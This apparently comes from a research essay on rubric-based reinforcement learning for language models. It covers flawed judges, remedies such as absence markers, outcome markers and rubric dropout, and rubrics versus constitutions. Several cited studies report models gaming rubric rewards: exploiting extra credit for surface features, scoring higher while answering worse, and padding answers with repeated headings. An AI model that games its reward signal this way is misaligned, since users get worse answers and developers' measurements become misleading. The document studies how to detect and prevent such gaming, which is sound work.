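A bad answer can score highly because the judge made an error or because the criteria have a gap, and the two problems need different fixes. To isolate judge errors, Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. In one example, the criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the judge gave credit to an answer that only mentioned that guidelines vary by region.

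In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria the same but built a known error into the score by giving extra credit for a surface feature, such as particular words or praise of the answer itself. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the extra credit, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier when the feature was already relatively common in good answers. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but this suggests that a marker like "opens with code" could be especially easy to exploit, because it often accompanies the trait.

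The way the criteria are combined may also matter. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation and attributes the problem to the weighted sum. The study trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and *appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

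| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria scored separately and added | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, each met only as a whole | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that fails it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Ordinary training raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. Making answers 42 per cent shorter barely helped, but combining the same criteria differently recovered about a third of the loss.

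Summing the scores cannot fully explain the result, though. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, so that the model could not make up for one failure elsewhere, appropriateness was still only 36.9, which is 17 points below the untrained model. This version gave the model less to learn from, because most of its answers to the same request received identical scores. But the criteria probably also lacked something, such as a limit on unrequested advice, as Mahmoud and colleagues would expect.

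When people find coding answers that score highly but lack the trait, they should apply the markers to each answer by hand. If an answer fails a marker that the check recorded as met, the check is at fault. If it meets every marker, the set of markers is incomplete. If the checks correctly found a serious failure but the total is still high, the scoring rule needs to change, for example by making that marker a requirement.

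### How well the remedies work

*Absence markers* are the most direct response to rubrics that mostly reward adding things. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) labels some criteria as "pitfalls", alongside essential, important and optional ones. The closest test of their effect used the conditions in the last row of the table. Each one fails a group of criteria if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. Before training, these conditions clearly changed what the score rewarded, since adding a needless high-risk test lowered it by 5.8 points with them, compared with 1.4 when the researchers only grouped the original criteria. After training, however, removing the conditions lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which could easily be chance with three runs of each version.

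An empty answer also meets every absence marker, and no list of these markers can cover every way an answer can go wrong. For coding, they are most useful for specific faults that the least-effort review has found, such as hiding an error.

*Outcome markers* are harder to satisfy with superficial changes because they test what the answer achieves, for example by running code on dates the model has not seen. Fan and Yoon apply the idea to prose. A small model tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only the trained model's answer, and the score depends partly on how many it gets right. They keep only questions that the small model cannot answer without the trained model's answer. Their full method raised accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6 to 20 percentage points over ordinary rubric training. It also changed the judging and revised the rubrics, so the small model's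 contribution to the gain is unknown.

An outcome marker covers only the outcome it tests, so correct code would pass even if it were too dense for the user to adapt.

Leaving out criteria at random is the cheapest remedy to try. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed roughly 30 or 50 per cent of each rubric's criteria at every training step, using the same selection for all answers to a request. They hoped that a shortcut which satisfies one criterion would be less attractive if that criterion often disappeared. A stronger judge, which took no part in training, scored the results on separate questions. For the larger of their main models, Qwen3-8B, the scores were as follows:

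| Questions and training | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, about 50% left out | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about 50% left out | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The method slows the decline but does not prevent it. On the science questions, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given 67.5, ten points more than the late average with criteria left out. Finding that point requires occasional checks by a better judge during training. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the criteria in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write them without the criteria. This likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the best score from the stronger judges. But it measures only how well the model has absorbed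 the existing criteria, so it would not reveal a missing one.

Randomly omitting markers that are part of the trait could be harmful. If the selection leaves out "The code gives the right result", wrong code isn't marked down for failing that marker. It seems safer to keep such markers in every selection and omit only the others. Overlapping markers also weaken the method. If three markers test nearly the same thing and each is independently left out half the time, all three are left out together only 12.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results when they left out similar criteria as a group.

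Repairing a rubric before training also looks useful, though it improves the finished model less than it improves the rubric. RubricArmor was best on 13 of 15 measures across three trained models. On one measure that corrects for answer length, it beat the next-best method by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. The repairs depend on a model detecting the flaws, so any it misses will remain. This is a good reason to have a subject expert do at least one round of the review.

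A *separate overall judgement* can reveal faults that no marker mentions. The judge in the fifth row of the earlier table gives one score, which is sometimes close to an overall judgement, but it still reads the criteria, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a model were trained on judgements made without them. Such judgements can also vary greatly between judges. In the same research, two judges who saw no criteria compared science answers from before and after training. One preferred the untrained model in 1.2 per cent of pairs and the other in 90.3 per cent.

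An overall judgement is probably most useful if it stays out of training, because including it in the reward would reward the model for exploiting the judgement's mistakes too. People could regularly label a small sample of answers for the trait. If the marker score keeps rising while fewer answers have the trait, developers should stop training and find out why.

### Specific behaviours or general principles

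Training on the purpose of the trait instead of a list of behaviours might also avoid these problems. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats the two approaches as ends of a scale. A *constitution* is a set of general principles that apply to every request, and a rubric turns such principles into criteria for a particular request. For example, "Give the user code they can run and adapt" is closer to the general end than "The code includes its imports".

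In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu and colleagues (2023) tested an extreme case by training models on feedback from another model that relied on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models learned to avoid several harmful behaviours not named in the principle, such as expressing a desire for power. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular harms. The experiment used early models and concerned safety, so it is only weak evidence about how to train a coding style.

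Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models raises a further concern about narrow rules. In its example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a user discusses an emotional topic, even when this does not serve that user, might learn more broadly to protect itself rather than meet the person's needs. Similarly, a model trained to give code to people who asked "why" might learn that looking helpful matters more than answering the question. Anthropic presents its concern as a risk, not an experimental result, but it is another reason to include exceptions in training.

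Some evidence suggests that narrow criteria produce broad habits. In Rubric Dropout, by the end of training with all the criteria, every science answer the model wrote ran to the maximum length, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. But those answers were all in one subject, and they show a writing habit rather than a change in what the model values.

Explicit rules also have advantages. Developers can see which rule an answer broke, users can predict what the model will do, and a program can often check the rule without anyone's judgement. A general principle still needs a judge to apply it, and training can also reinforce answers that the judge wrongly approves. For example, running code is a better test than asking a judge whether it follows the principle "Give the user code that works".

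A model can also be trained on example answers instead of rules or principles. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model trained on existing examples, without any scores, reached an appropriateness of 66.3, well above the untrained model and every model in the table, but had lower accuracy on two tests of medical and scientific knowledge. For a trait like this one, where people can recognise a good answer fairly easily, a collection of good examples may be a better starting point than a reward.

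If a developer does use the markers for training, the safest ones to reward are those that are part of the trait and that a program can test on new inputs. "Opens with code" and "prose under 120 words" are better kept for measurement, because they are only evidence of the trait. A model can learn to produce them without becoming more likely to give working examples.
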